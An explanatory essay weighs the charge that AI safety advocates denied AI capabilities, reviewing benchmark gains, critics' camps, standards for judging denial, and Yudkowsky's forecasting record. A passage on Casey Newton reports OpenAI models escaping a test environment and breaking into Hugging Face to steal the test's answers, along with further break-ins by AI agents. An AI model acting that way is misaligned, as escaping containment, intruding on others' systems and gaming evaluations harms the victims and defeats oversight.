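# Were AI safety advocates in denial about AI capabilities? The charge and the record

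## What has changed in AI, and who is called a safety advocate

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its advocates include researchers, campaigners and some of the scientists who invented the methods behind current AI. Some critics say these advocates doubted or denied what AI could do and should now accept the evidence of rapid gains. Judging that charge requires knowing what the gains are and who is meant by "safety advocates", because people use the term for groups with very different views of AI's power.

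Most current AI uses deep learning. Developers take a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and tune those numbers on large amounts of data until the network performs well. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A capability is something that tests or use show an AI system can do, whatever one thinks of how it does it.

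Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do any mental task a person can, but writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024, used the related term "human-level AI" and defined it as a system that does roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than people do. Several interviewees called this definition dumb and answered with their own.

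### The gains

Mathematics gives the clearest record of AI progress because its answers are right or wrong. The research group Epoch AI maintains a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) called FrontierMath, whose hardest part is Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported a new record of 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

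OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but the scores give little evidence that this access helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% on the ones it had, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. OpenAI's own table also lists a score of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic.

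On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recounts that Alpöge found it working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. No one will read all of it, so confidence has to come from the checking, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes in four parts. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written by different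 people in different programming languages, accepted the full proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged many of the same checks from the day of release, including an error-free compile of all 175,187 modules. The theorem is settled, though one can still argue about how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude.

Most paid work is very different from number theory, and AI started out worse at it and has further to go. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents (models that can act through software as well as answer questions) on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

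The most widely shared measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a human expert. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against task length. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the modeled chance is 1 / (1 + exp(*b* log *t* − *a*)), with *a* and *b* fitted to that agent. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or exp(*a*/*b*).

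This number, which people often misread, measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

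According to Williams, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval on the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few tasks long enough to measure such models well, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

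It has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new measurements and was published on the same day as the Riemann proof. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline figures from The Information, which are that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

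However, equal multiples on this scale do not always represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026) refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a 30-minute task is scarcely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the correction leaves the recent gains largely unchanged.

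### Where the systems still fall short

A computer can often check answers in mathematics and code. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and is harder to do when success is vague or slow to appear. METR's November update included work of this sort. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

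*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations tied to METR's chart with company data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times longer than OpenAI measured in its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google did. This is stronger evidence against people who extend the chart to all work than against METR, which says in its own notes that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs and predicts that horizons across the economy will differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam, too, calls the systems' capabilities impressive.

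*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 problems that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and across the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

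Every family in the test grew from a problem that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial run, so that lower figure doesn't estimate how often AI fails ordinary simple questions. It does show an unevenness in performance that contributes to the dispute over AI's abilities. Given several attempts, those same five models could solve every family in the test. A person who posts a screenshot of a chatbot miscounting mugs and a person who posts a new theorem may both be reporting accurately.

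Scores can also depend heavily on how a test is run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, using OpenAI's own software set-up. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for every company.

### Who the "safety advocates" are

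By 2023, the public argument about AI had split into camps. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) observed that one camp talked about dangers in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics or integrity, and others in terms of security or economics. They used "the AI safety people" to mean those who warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Others use the term more loosely, for nearly anyone who criticises the industry.

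Extinction-risk advocates campaign or do research because advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning. Schneier and Sanders are critical of this camp, but they recall that the pair spent years arguing with critics who doubted that a computer could ever match the abilities of the human mind. More recently, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and that such speed would be "likely to cause everyone to die". Members of this group disagree about what the first human-level AI will look like. In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, whose subjects all took extinction risk at least somewhat seriously,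 seven expected it to resemble the language models of the day and four expected something quite different.

Present-harms critics worry mainly about the harm AI already does. Their examples include policing software that worsens racial bias, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. The group includes Cathy O'Neil, Timnit Gebru, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Google dismissed Gebru, then a co-leader of its AI ethics team, after she pointed out risks in building ever-larger language models.

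Hype critics argue that AI companies and the press overstate what the technology can do or earn. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent hype critic, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. The linguist Emily Bender goes further and objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing since 1956.

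A fourth group accepts the gains but expects their effects to arrive slowly. Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism" and attributes it to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, among others. They doubt that AI will soon improve itself very quickly, surpass people at virtually everything and transform the world within a few years, but they do not dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete. Williams leans towards their view but concedes that none of their arguments is decisive, and that the people they disagree with may be wrong only about speed and scale.

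These groups overlap. Gebru and Bender criticise both present harms and hype, and treat the two as one complaint. In *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' near?"), Gebru and Bender (2026) discuss a run of AI announcements in the months before the Riemann proof. They argue that experts who examined the hacking incidents found poor security behind them, that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked, and that talk of a "runaway model" lets a company shift its responsibility onto its product.

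How much a person worries about AI is a separate question from how powerful they think it is. Some people who think AI is powerful worry about it and others don't, and the same is true of people who think it is weak.

| | Alarmed about AI | Not alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks AI is very powerful, or soon will be** | Zvi Mowshowitz: AI may soon improve itself, and people may die of it (Mowshowitz) | Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the company Inflection AI: the answer is to accelerate technology (Schneier and Sanders) |
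| **Doubts this, or expects it to come slowly** | Timnit Gebru: companies exaggerate their products and dodge responsibility for them (Gebru and Bender) | Rodney Brooks, roboticist: dangers will not be sudden, and there will be time to change course (Schneier and Sanders) |

The right-hand column is rougher than the left. Hoffman's and Brooks's remarks date from 2023 or earlier, and Hoffman's place in the top row is inferred from the fact that he staked a company on the technology. The left-hand column matters more for the charge of denial. Mowshowitz and Gebru both want AI companies restrained, so a casual observer might call either one a safety advocate, but they disagree about how capable AI is, so some people object to judging them together.

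## How the charge is argued and what would prove it

The charge that safety advocates are in denial has four steps:

1. They said that AI could not do certain things, or would not do them soon.
2. AI now does those things.
3. They still reject the evidence that it does.
4. They should therefore accept it and, in a stronger version, everyone else should put less trust in their warnings.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that someone was wrong, but showing denial also requires step 3. A prediction that put progress too early or too late is a forecast error, and anyone who makes many predictions will make some errors. Capability denial means rejecting a capability after good evidence for it is available, which is a more serious fault than doubting it beforehand, when everyone was guessing.

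Suppose someone said in 2019 that no computer program would write useful software before 2035. They were wrong, but if they now openly use an AI coding tool, they are not in denial. They are in denial if they still insist that the tool must be copying its programs from somewhere after watching it write programs to specifications nobody had used before. People can also be in denial without having predicted anything. Someone who took no interest in AI until November 2026, and then dismissed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a publicity stunt, skipped step 1 and went straight to step 3.

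Whether a statement doubting that proof counts as denial depends on when it was made. It was reasonable on the day Alpöge released the proof, but the same statement was denial once the independent checks had confirmed it.

Whether a person is in denial also depends on exactly what they reject. A critic is not denying a capability by saying that a model solved a problem but understood nothing, that it costs too much to run, or that success on tests will not carry over to jobs. Those claims may be false, but testing them requires different evidence, and Epoch AI's trial of office tasks suggests that the claim about jobs is partly right even now. Much of the writing about AI "denial" conflates these claims.

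Step 4 moves from a mistake about what AI can do to a judgement about whether it is dangerous, and that move needs its own argument. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes one about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. It argues that his history of confident, dramatic beliefs about technology is a reason to defer to him less on risk. The fault it describes is mainly overconfidence, which is different from refusing evidence.

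### Who has accused whom

The phrase "capabilities denial" seems to have come from people who fear AI, who aimed it at people who think AI is weak. In 2023 a user of an online forum popular with extinction-risk advocates proposed the term in a post that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote to the user's instructions. The user applied it to anyone who says AI systems are much less powerful than they are, including experts on bias in AI, and wanted such people described to the public as science deniers. The motive is clear, because arguments about extinction assume that AI can become extremely powerful, and they sound absurd to anyone who regards a chatbot as a toy.

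A longer post on the same forum in October 2025 directed the accusation at the general public. It argued that people who dislike AI will come to think it is bad in every respect, including at its job, and will then dismiss warnings about it. Its main example was Reddit users who insisted that real footage of Chinese humanoid robots was AI-generated. The post called this weak evidence, reported finding no polling on the question, and suggested that AI companies' own exaggerations were probably feeding the disbelief. This caution was fair, since viewers may call a real robot video fake simply because they have seen many fake ones.

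The technology writer Casey Newton had meanwhile drawn a similar line between people who think AI is "real and dangerous", as he did, and people who think it is "fake and it sucks". Riley (2024) recounts this division in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and replies that Newton misdescribed both who the sceptics are and what they believe.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk accuses the mainstream press of three kinds of denial in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an essay that appears to date from mid-2025. Some articles dismiss AI as incompetent. Others call it a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Bender, Gebru and two colleagues used in 2021 for a system that stitches word patterns together without reference to meaning. Still others say that people have vastly overstated its economic impact.

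Mounk calls the first kind the purest form of denialism, and it is the only one that amounts to capability denial. The parrot argument concerns how models work, and Mounk concedes that they do predict the next word, which is uncontested. The economic argument is a forecast. Mounk admits that the promised productivity gains had not arrived, and attributes the delay to the time firms and regulated professions take to reorganise. Someone who expects a longer delay than Mounk does has made a different forecast, and the outcome will show which was more accurate.

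The essay's main named example for the incompetence claim is Jia Tolentino, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that AI was "frankly gross" and admitted never having used ChatGPT. That shows a lack of curiosity more clearly than a refusal of evidence. Mounk also overstates AI's abilities, writing that in most fields AI engines "now rival all but the most gifted humans". The first Remote Labor Index results, from October 2025, were far below that level.

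Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, made a psychological version of the accusation in *The rise of AI denialism*, which Big Think published in late 2025. Rosenberg argued that society was entering the first stage of grief because people could not face losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. The article accused pundits and influencers, without naming any, who had said after GPT-5's mixed reception that summer that progress had stalled and that AI's output was "slop". Like the forum users, Rosenberg is worried about AI, and has written about the risks of superintelligence for well over a decade.

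The best evidence in Rosenberg's essay comes from a survey of computer scientists in late 2019 and early 2020. They gave a 75% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. By 2025 language models had gone far past that, and Rosenberg notes that GPT-5 outscored every human team at the world finals of a university programming contest. This is a good example of experts underestimating AI, but it doesn't show that the influencers Rosenberg accuses were in denial. They were not the people surveyed, and the essay gives no evidence that the computer scientists went on to deny this progress.

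Richard Stevens, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, replied in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* He defines denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts, notes that denial in the grief sense is a common reaction to bad news, and objects that Rosenberg shifts between the two meanings. He also objects that Rosenberg's essay names nobody, so readers can't check whether anyone holds the views it attacks, and that the label prejudices them against the critics. Both objections are sound. But his examples of real denialism, such as "AI doesn't exist" and "AI systems never improve", set too strict a standard. A person can accept that AI exists and improves and still deny a particular capability that tests have established.

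Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, rejects the label for another reason. Bender argues that talk of denial makes the debate about whether AI is real, when the critics want to debate the harm that companies do in making and selling these systems and whether anyone has to accept them. This is a fair account of what the critics care about. A union can oppose the use of a chatbot in its members' workplace without having an opinion on the chatbot's benchmark scores.

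Bender's essay is less convincing about testing. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor and AI enthusiast, had urged critics on a podcast to try hard to make AI work before walking away, because a stringent test needs the hardest case. Bender answers, "No, thank you," and says it is not a critic's job to do the companies' testing for them. Critics have no obligation to do it, but one who says what the systems cannot do and declines to look at the best attempts has no good way of finding out when the claim stops being true.

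In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) names and quotes the accused, who are left-wing writers and magazines, mostly American. The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program" and a "spicy autocomplete machine". Similar lines come from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. A social media post saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" drew more than 70,000 likes. Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender and the stochastic parrots paper, which has around 8,000 citations, and allows that it may have been defensible in 2023.

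Most of these quotations are about whether a model thinks, knows or understands. *The New Republic* wrote that chatbots "cannot 'think' or 'understand' language", and a model could prove a hundred theorems without refuting that. Kagan-Kans has a stronger case against people who treat "it only predicts words" as if it settled what AI can do now and will be able to do later. It doesn't, because a simple training task can produce a system with a wide range of skills. This bad inference may well lead to denial, but to show that a given writer is in denial, a reader would have to find that writer rejecting a particular result.

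Newton came closer to doing so in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, posted about OpenAI's troubles on the social network Bluesky and got many hostile replies. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton answers three of the arguments from those replies.

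One was that the affair was a marketing stunt. Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, had failed to notice for several days and had ended up dealing with law enforcement, which would be a strange way to advertise. People who made the marketing argument were rejecting evidence that the event had happened as described, so "denial" fits them reasonably well. Other users said that there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. They accepted that the break-in had occurred but disputed how to explain it. Newton's retort that a company under attack will not much care whether its attacker is sentient is a good one, but it is about danger, and he and those users did not disagree about capability.

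Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, makes the difference explicit by criticizing people who deny the risk. Futrelle lists further break-ins by AI agents and calls for aggressive regulation, but notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case showed only coordination and persistence, not superhuman intelligence. Someone could accept that AI has every capability Futrelle describes and still think the risk is small. The article appeared in *The Nation*, one of the magazines Kagan-Kans had quoted seven months earlier for belittling AI, which is a reason to judge writers individually rather than by where they publish.

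None of these writers accuses extinction-risk advocates of denying what AI can do, and no well-known text appears to do so. The charge would fit them poorly, because their central claim is that AI may become powerful enough to kill everyone. The closest complaint is that Yudkowsky once doubted neural networks, the method that later produced current AI. He has since conceded the misjudgement, so the complaint meets steps 1 and 2 but not step 3. The full charge has a plausible target only if "safety advocates" includes everyone who wants AI companies restrained, whatever they think of the technology.

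### The opposite charge

Critics much more often accuse extinction-risk advocates of exaggerating. In August 2025, days after the release of GPT-5, the White House adviser on AI, David Sacks, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a common and usually mocking name for these advocates. Lichtenberg (2025) sets out Sacks's four reasons in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

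According to Sacks, the doomers had expected one model to start improving itself and leave all its rivals behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models were clustering around similar scores, and companies kept overtaking one another. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. Start-ups would divide up the specialised work, so no single system would capture all the value. People were still needed to supply context, write prompts, check the output and repeat the process, and Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

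Sacks's point about competition has held up well, since OpenAI and Anthropic still share the lead at the end of 2026. Models can now finish tasks long enough that his point about constant supervision is outdated. But he was describing AI as it was in August 2025, and his description could be accurate for that time even if it was a poor guide to the following year.

Sriram Krishnan, another adviser at the White House, went further and said that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". It could not have been proven wrong by then, because "imminent" sets no date that could have passed, and the best-known scenario of the year, *AI 2027*, still had well over a year to run. A disappointing product can be evidence of slower progress, but GPT-5 was weak evidence. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which contains the opening of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports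 that the model achieved record benchmark scores, but that technical bugs and OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal of its older models overshadowed any progress it had made.

The article draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem. She also pointed out that over the longer run, expert estimates of the time to AGI had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and 20.

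Russell's logic is sound, because a danger 20 years away is still a danger. But some advocates publish dates, which attract attention and funding, and those advocates can't use Russell's reply if the dates pass without incident. Most of the interviewees had lengthened their timelines slightly during the previous year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. People who ignored evidence would not have revised their timelines, although the gains of 2026 suggest that the change may have been in the wrong direction.

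Other critics object to what the exaggeration led to. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that by proclaiming that language models would soon change the world, extinction-risk advocates gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the models were vital to the nation's survival. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, had already argued that activists who wanted to slow AI down had only sped it up. Both complaints are hard to combine with the charge of denial, because people who refused to believe in a technology would not talk a government into racing for it. Still, the same person could have underestimated neural networks in 2010 and overestimated the speed of progress in 2025, and a movement with thousands of members will contain people who did each.

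Matthews, a former critic, defended the advocates in 2026. *The AI people have been right a lot* looks back at a 2015 conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Matthews, then a journalist, wrote an article for Vox worrying that a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from poor people and animals. Eleven years later, Matthews finds it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". The people at the conference who took AI seriously disagreed about how dangerous it was, but shared a belief that it would probably improve quickly and could matter enormously. Matthews regrets dismissing that belief.

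Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), a large funder of AI safety research, so the essay is not neutral. Its examples also come from memory. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the character of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. People who made equally bold bets and were wrong are less likely to come to mind, though Matthews does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation was badly wrong.

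The stronger evidence in the essay is a set of predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes. Matthews judges them very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. But they cover only one year, and Cotra's later piece, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows that people who worry about AI can also underestimate it.

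### What a fair record needs

A fair test of the charge starts with the exact words and the date they were said. Rosenberg doesn't name the influencers, so what they said can't be checked. Even an honest paraphrase tends to become stronger over time, so that "this model fails at arithmetic" becomes "she said AI would never do arithmetic". Showing denial also requires the date when good evidence for the capability became public. A statement made before then can only be a forecasting error, however stubborn it sounds now.

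The next problem is selection. Anyone who has written about AI for ten years has published at least one sentence that looks foolish today, and probably one that looks prophetic. Kagan-Kans takes a sentence or so from each of four magazines, and Matthews remembers three people whose careers went well. Either list can persuade a reader, but neither gives an error rate. Calculating one requires collecting every checkable claim a person made in a given period, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

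The same method has to apply to every group, and the software engineer Dan Luu has come close to doing this. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* discloses Luu's leanings, then checks the predictions of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. In 2022 Luu had examined the predictions of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, most of them far more hopeful about technology than Zitron, and found both the predictions and the reasoning behind them generally wrong. Anyone who suspects Luu of favouring a side can compare the two reviews.

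Claims about AI also come in different forms, and people often remember one form as another.

| Form of the claim | Example | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do this now | Sacks, August 2025: models are "still at zero" at setting their own objectives (Lichtenberg) | A system that could already do it on that date |
| AI will not do this by a certain date | A 2019 prediction that no program will write useful software before 2035 (invented) | A system that does it before the date |
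| AI will never do this by this method | The writer Tyler Austin Harper, 2025: language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything (Kagan-Kans) | A system built by that method that does it, if both sides agree on what "understand" means |

Forecasts that give probabilities have to be judged differently. The computer scientists who gave a 75% chance of AI writing simple code by 2033 were not strictly wrong when it happened early, since they had said it probably would. Their answer looks too cautious because it left a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 13 years. A firmer judgment would require many such forecasts, to check whether events they called 75% likely happened about three times in four.

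"Never by this method" claims cause the most disputes, because the method changes. Companies now add reinforcement learning to text prediction and connect their models to other software. A critic who said in 2020 that text prediction alone would never produce a mathematician can argue that the claim still stands. Whether that is a fair point or an excuse depends on how clearly the critic described the method at the time, which is another reason to keep the original wording.

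Both overestimates and underestimates of AI have to count as errors. If only underestimates count, someone who believes every optimistic claim about AI will get a perfect score. The record should therefore include Mounk's sentence about AI rivalling nearly everyone in most fields as well as the claim that chatbots are useless. It should also include confident dates for AGI that pass without AGI arriving, along with confident predictions that it never will.

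The record should also include later corrections, with their dates. Matthews's 2015 article is still wrong, but after the retraction nobody can call Matthews a denier. A person who corrects a mistake within months has done better than one who refuses for years as evidence accumulates. Many people do neither and just stop mentioning the prediction. Their silence isn't a correction or proof of denial, so step 3 should stay open until they say more.

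## Early writers on AI risk and neural networks

Among extinction-risk advocates, the charge of denial comes closest to fitting Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped turn worry about AI into a field of research, and for years he doubted neural networks, the method behind current AI. People who retell this story tend to merge three doubts: whether neural networks are a promising route to general intelligence, whether anyone can build an intelligence without understanding how it works, and whether powerful AI will come soon. Yudkowsky's posts from 2008 express the first two. On the third, he erred in the opposite direction early on, expecting powerful AI too soon.

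### What he doubted in 2008

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, from November 2008, Yudkowsky answered a question that strangers used to ask him. "Connectionist" is an older word for AI based on neural networks. "Logical" AI, also called symbolic AI or "good old-fashioned AI", consists of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by both. He wrote that logical AI would never amount to a general intelligence, even on "a computer the size of the moon". He thought successful marketing had given neural networks their reputation as the exciting alternative. He pointed out that they hadn't produced real AI in 30 years, but added that this alone didn't justify any particular conclusion.

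In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from the following month, Yudkowsky criticized the hope of building a mind without understanding it. He describes talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how a system works can't be what makes it work. He also said that anyone who built an AI that way would have no grounds for expecting it to turn out well. That second point is about safety, and the success of neural networks doesn't refute it. His wider doubt about building AI without understanding it has held up much worse.

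The procedures a language model uses to prove theorems form in its network during training. Nobody wrote them, and the model's developers mostly cannot read them.

A defender can say that this partly vindicates Yudkowsky, because developers made up for their lack of understanding with enormous amounts of data and computing power. He may also have been thinking of networks that run an algorithm their builders chose, not networks that learn new algorithms in training. But those posts would have led few readers in 2008 to expect this approach to produce GPT-4 within 15 years. An author deserves no credit for foresight if a statement is vague enough to fit either outcome.

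In the same period, he wrote enthusiastically about a robotics project that used artificial neurons. He liked that the researchers had imitated a piece of biology whose workings they knew in detail. He consistently held that general intelligence would come from a design its makers understood. That claim is narrower than "neural networks don't work", but it still favored a different approach from the one behind the systems that now prove theorems.

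### Forecasts that came too soon

Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky had expected powerful AI within about two decades. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his 1999 message to a mailing list, written when he was about 20. He gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a "seed AI", meaning one that improves itself, and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. The post presents this as a forecast that nanotechnology had at least a 70% chance of killing everyone, but the quoted message doesn't divide the risk by cause. As a remedy, he proposed building AI as fast as possible, and his most optimistic date for his own project was 2006.

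In October 2000 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, published its best guess that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In the same statement, it denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". It planned to work out a complete blueprint of a mind, one subsystem at a time. The companies that built today's language models took nearly the opposite approach. They needed better designs too, but much of their progress came from adding data and computing power. In 2000 the institute expected AI far too soon and underestimated the approach that later succeeded.

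Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, cited both early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, his 2022 review of Yudkowsky's record. His third example was Yudkowsky's argument, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a small team might build an AI that suddenly outstripped the rest of the world, and that the AI might not need much computing power. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky for treating the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. He thought Yudkowsky had put too much weight on "coherence arguments", which hold that an agent that avoids certain self-defeating choices must act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value.

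The evidence on computing power has gone against Yudkowsky, since image recognition, game-playing and language models all advanced by using more of it. The rest of his debate with Hanson is harder to judge. Hanson expected many organisations to make progress by gradually accumulating useful pieces. The core design of a modern network is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it is general and simple enough to write in a few dozen lines of code. But the leading firms are huge and constantly overtake each other.

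Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked and later explained how he chose them. Some years before, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list threads and come away thinking that a dramatic, confident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then realised that they were probably a biased sample and that a longer search would turn up more favourable ones. He did not want to spend time on a full count, so he dropped any claim that they were representative.

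This doesn't change the fact that each example is an error, or at least a statement that looks overconfident, but it means the examples can't be used to calculate an error rate or to show that Yudkowsky did worse than other people who wrote as much about the future for as long. Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his larger conclusion that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. After readers suggested a kinder interpretation of the coherence arguments, he said he might leave that example out.

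Garfinkel still defended using the nanotechnology forecast as an example. Some readers had compared it to a silly high-school essay that anyone might have written. He replied that very few people in their late teens and early twenties decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also noted that the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today. That is a good reason to take the example seriously, however Garfinkel found it. It is evidence of a tendency to expect too much of technology too soon, which is close to the opposite of denying what AI can do.

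### Admissions and defences

Yudkowsky has also admitted to expecting too little. In a written conversation from late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how strongly the abilities of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, counted against his view of intelligence. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint". He was referring to Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who had expected large gains from making networks bigger. Yudkowsky thought this view was close to that of the safety researcher Paul Christiano, with whom he had a bet on how soon AI would excel at competition mathematics.

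He went further in 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers, the network design behind language models, would not get all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 had already gone past the point where he thought the approach would stop. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a TED talk that year, he guessed that building AI smarter than humanity would take at most two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

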